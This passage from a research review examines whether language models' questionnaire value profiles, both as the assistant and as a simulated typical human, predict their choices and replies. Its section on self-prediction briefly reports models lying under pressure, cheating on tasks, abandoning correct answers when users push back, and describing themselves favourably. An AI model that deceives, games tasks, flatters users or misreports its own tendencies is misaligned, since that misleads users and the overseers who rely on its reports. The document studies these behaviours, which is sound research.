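A gap of zero would be equally hard to interpret. The model might give the assistant and the typical human the same values because it has learned that people really do hold those values, or because the assistant's preferences have biased its estimate. The prompt might also have failed to move the model out of the assistant's role. Comparing the estimate with survey data can reveal an error, and activations along the Assistant Axis might show whether the model left the assistant's role.

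To show persona-driven behaviour, a model must also do more than change its answers to a questionnaire. Gilg and colleagues' characters chose different tasks, which is some evidence that describing a character can affect what a model does. But their prompts stated many of the preferences in advance. A prompt to answer as a typical human states none, so a model could rate tradition higher under that prompt and still make the same choices it makes as the assistant.

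## Does either profile predict what the model does?

A difference between two questionnaire profiles matters in practice only if at least one of them predicts what the model does. Otherwise, the human role changes little besides the model's questionnaire answers.

A profile can predict behaviour in two ways. Within one model, the values it ranks highest may usually determine its choices when values conflict. Across models, those with the highest benevolence scores may also act most generously. One can hold without the other. For example, if every assistant ranked benevolence first and acted on it equally often, the scores would predict choices within each model but would not distinguish between models.

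### Do questionnaire scores match the replies a model favours?

Song and colleagues' result, a correlation of only about 0.3 between eight models' questionnaire rankings and their reply probabilities, concerns prediction within a model. The replies came from the Value Portrait collection, which has 104 real queries with five possible replies each. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if those ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores for the value. Song and colleagues then scored each value c as

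score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_s (average of log P(r | s) over the replies r that express c)

where S_c is the set of queries with at least one such reply, and P(r | s) is the probability that the model answers query s with reply r.

On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For reply probabilities, the figure was about 4%, no better than chance. A model that agrees with one benevolence item usually agrees with the others, but it doesn't consistently favour benevolent replies from one query to the next.

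The replies are not unrelated to values, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. But the probability of a whole reply also depends on its length and wording. Adjusting for length did not remove the difference between the two methods, though the wording could still add a lot of noise. Noise lowers a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(R_q × R_g)

where R_q and R_g are the reliabilities of the questionnaire profile and the reply profile. If R_q is 0.74 (the correlation between the two questionnaires) and R_g is only 0.30, an invented figure, then an observed correlation of 0.31 corresponds to a true one of about 0.66. The study gives good evidence that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to these probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the models have no stable values.

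Song and colleagues' explanation is that models can tell which value a questionnaire item measures. They asked models whether an item measures a given value and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for perfect recognition. The average was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the queries and replies. When they rewrote the questionnaire items to hide the value, the share of variation that the value explained fell from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed the drop. When they did the same to a personality questionnaire, the corresponding share fell from 49% to 24%, and all eight models showed the drop.

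### Does a human role carry over from ratings to replies?

Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models roles such as a left-wing person or someone over 80. They compared the resulting change in value scores with how the same groups differ in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if the differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

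| Role | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The columns could differ because questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure. A model playing an 80-year-old can recognise an item about tradition and recall that older people value tradition, but a query about a quarrel between friends contains no such cue. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express the values of the people they play.

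They describe the changes in the replies as incoherent, because contrasting roles such as male and female gave opposite signs. But they measured each change from the model's answers without a role. In this notation, the change for a group g is

E_g − A = (E_g − E) + (E − A)

The first term is the difference between the group and a typical human, and the second is the change from the assistant to any human. The survey comparison has no equivalent of the second. If the second term were much larger than the first, every role would move the replies in roughly the same direction. Men and women differ from the average person in opposite directions, so the similarity would be positive for one and negative for the other, by a similar amount. The results for gender, politics and education are close to this pattern, which would automatically make the average similarity close to zero.

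If so, the replies still don't reflect differences between groups, but playing a person may change the replies in one consistent way. Measuring the changes from a typical-human prompt instead would test this.

An estimated human norm (E) obtained with a questionnaire may be a fair estimate of how people fill in questionnaires, since the items prompt the model to recall the relevant information. But the result suggests that E is much weaker evidence of how the model would reply to someone while playing a typical human.

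### Do short answers match long ones?

The replies in that study were written in advance. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had models write their own replies, to see whether the values behind a short decision are also the most prominent in a longer answer. They used the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to disclose one's health status. Each action was linked to a set of values, and choosing it counted toward the strength of those values.

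For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the agreement modestly.

Part of the mismatch may come from the methods, because the first argument a model writes may not be the one that decides the case. Comparing long answers with each other avoids this problem. Preferences based on 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either agreed with preferences based on five. So even with one method, the profile depends on how much the model writes. An assistant profile based on single-number ratings is even further from the long answers users often receive.

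### Do models act less altruistically than they claim?

The two studies above compare rankings, while *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares levels. It reports that 24 models described themselves as 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time.

The first figure comes from 15 statements that the models rated from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, which is 77.5% of the way up the scale. The second figure is the share of altruistic choices in 17 scenarios that each had two options, for example resting on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move.

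These percentages are not on the same scale. A model that gives every statement a 6 scores 83% on self-rating, but a 6 isn't a prediction that it will make the generous choice 83% of the time. The percentage of generous choices depends on how much the model would have to give up in each scenario. A model that would give away $10 but not $100 scores 100% on a test of small gifts and 0% on a test of large ones, though its self-rating is the same. An easier set of scenarios could therefore have closed the gap or reversed it. In a pilot that also offered a balanced option, every model chose that option every time.

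The scenarios also have the model advise a friend, as Andric acknowledges. Telling a friend to keep $100 instead of donating all of it may be kind to the friend. In one scenario, the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and waiting may simply be good safety advice.

The correlation across models avoids the problem of scale because it measures only whether models with higher self-reported altruism also make altruistic choices more often. It was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With 24 models, the data are consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one.

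### Is a self-description about the model itself?

A better comparison is to ask models to predict how often they will behave in a certain way and then measure how often they do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) and nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In one evaluation, they recorded for each academic subject how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

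They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its predictions about itself should be more accurate than these general ones.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
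| Its answers about itself, after seeing the test items | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing the items improved prediction, but asking about the model itself did not. A version that presented the situations as conflicts between the model's stated values reached only 0.09. The larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general.

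The 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because it averages several models' predictions and averaging cancels errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so models predicted themselves almost no better than they predicted each other. The answers did contain a little information that other models' behaviour did not, since they still correlated 0.12 with the model's own behaviour after accounting for that of other models.

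Asking models about themselves had a clearer effect on the level of their answers. When a high rate would be harmful, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) found another kind of difference when four models chose which qualities a future update should improve. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7% of comparisons when the update was for itself and in 37.1% when it was for another assistant. Both results are consistent with models presenting themselves favourably, though Yazan did not test behaviour.

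Part of A may therefore be a general picture of AI assistants, adjusted to look good. But Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure how well a model predicts which situations will make it misbehave, not how accurately it describes its overall priorities. A model could correctly report that it puts honesty above loyalty and still fail to predict which scenario will make it lie. The study also doesn't test E, because its general questions were about AI agents, not people.

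### When do stated values predict behaviour?

Blandfort and Pawar also cite work in which stated preferences or values predicted behavior. The strongest results come from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which five models chose the one they preferred from every pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate queries, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to donate to. For each model, the ranking based on its preferences and the ranking based on its advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

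This is a strong link between a stated preference and advice a user could act on. However, asking for donation advice is close to asking the preference question again, and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Refusals are less similar to the original question, and all five models refused more often when asked for advice about entities they ranked lower, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Controversy could explain some of this, since a disputed organisation might rank low and also lead a model to avoid the topic.

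The link nearly disappeared when the models had to do a task on an entity's behalf. When correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the models that did better, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they had too little data to detect a small one.

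Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same with writing. They measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund either an outcome they ranked highly or one they ranked low. Judges who could not see the outcome compared the texts.

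| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | 51.2% |
| Urged to perform well or not | 76.8% |
| Described as "world-class" or as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference. A few words about who the model is affected the quality of its writing more than a strongly preferred outcome did. Slama and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained assistants to do good work for anyone. If so, preferences would have little effect on quality.

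*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is often cited on this side, but it supports a different claim. For each of 28 models, it ranked 16 values by how often they won in 3,000 dilemmas about AI conduct. These rankings predicted the models' scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists attempts to obtain harmful help. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to resist better (a rank correlation of 0.51), while those that ranked care higher tended to resist less well (−0.48).

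Chiu and colleagues used models' choices, rather than their stated values, as the predictor. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, the answers did not match the models' choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the study doesn't show that models choose the opposite of what they state.

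Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, also started from behaviour, inferring rankings from models' replies to queries that set two values against each other. An automated auditor then held longer conversations with four models, and the rankings predicted better than chance which value would take priority. But they had chosen models with some of the most reliable rankings, and pairs of values with large predicted differences. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values mostly did not reduce refusals. They present the work as an interim note.

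Even preferences inferred from answers to specific questions may only partly predict what a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such preferences to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

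A measurement seems to predict a model's behaviour best when it resembles that behaviour, as when preferences between charities predict advice about charities. A questionnaire profile doesn't resemble most behaviour, because the questions are about values in general and don't specify a situation.

### How could researchers test both profiles?

A direct test would measure A and E on the same questionnaire, then give the model a set of choices twice, once as the assistant and once as a typical human. Each choice would set two values against each other without naming them. Researchers could then fit

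log-odds(i over j) = α(A_i − A_j) + γ(E_i − E_j)

where the left side is the log-odds that the model picks the option expressing value i over the one expressing value j. They would estimate α and γ separately for the assistant's choices and the human character's choices. A large α means that the assistant profile helps predict the choices, and a large γ means that the estimated human norm does.

| Result | Most likely reading |
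|---|---|
| A predicts the assistant's choices and E predicts the human character's | Each profile describes how its own character behaves |
| A predicts both | The assistant's priorities persist in the human role |
| E predicts both | The model acts more like the people it imagines than like its self-description |
| Neither predicts either | The gap is confined to questionnaires |

A and E often rank values similarly, so many choices would fit both profiles. The most informative choices are between two values that the profiles rank in opposite orders. For example, if the assistant puts self-direction above tradition and the imagined human does the reverse, the profiles predict different choices.

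The test would also need another model's A as a control. If the other model's A predicts the assistant's choices equally well, the profile describes assistants in general, as Blandfort and Pawar found for self-descriptions. The everyday tasks that Arunasalam and colleagues gave to models and crowdworkers would be a useful starting point, because they don't mention values and include human choices for comparison.

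The stated preferences and the choices being compared must also come from the same character. In *Lit Review Stated vs Revealed Preferences*, Nottingham criticises an earlier study by Gu and colleagues for prompts that cast the model as a man called Peter with an $80,000 income. If the model states preferences as the assistant but makes choices as Peter, a mismatch is not evidence that either character is inconsistent.

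No study appears to have run this whole test. Song and colleagues came closest. They measured both ratings and reply probabilities under human roles, but the roles were demographic groups, and they compared the changes with survey data instead of testing whether each role's ratings predicted its replies. Gilg and colleagues used the model's activations to predict the choices of several characters, but they did not use a questionnaire or include a typical human.

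In the potion game, GPT-5 played almost identically with and without a human role. A first check, then, is whether a model's choices change between the two roles. If they don't, they can't show that the assistant profile guides the model as an assistant and the human profile guides it when it plays a human.
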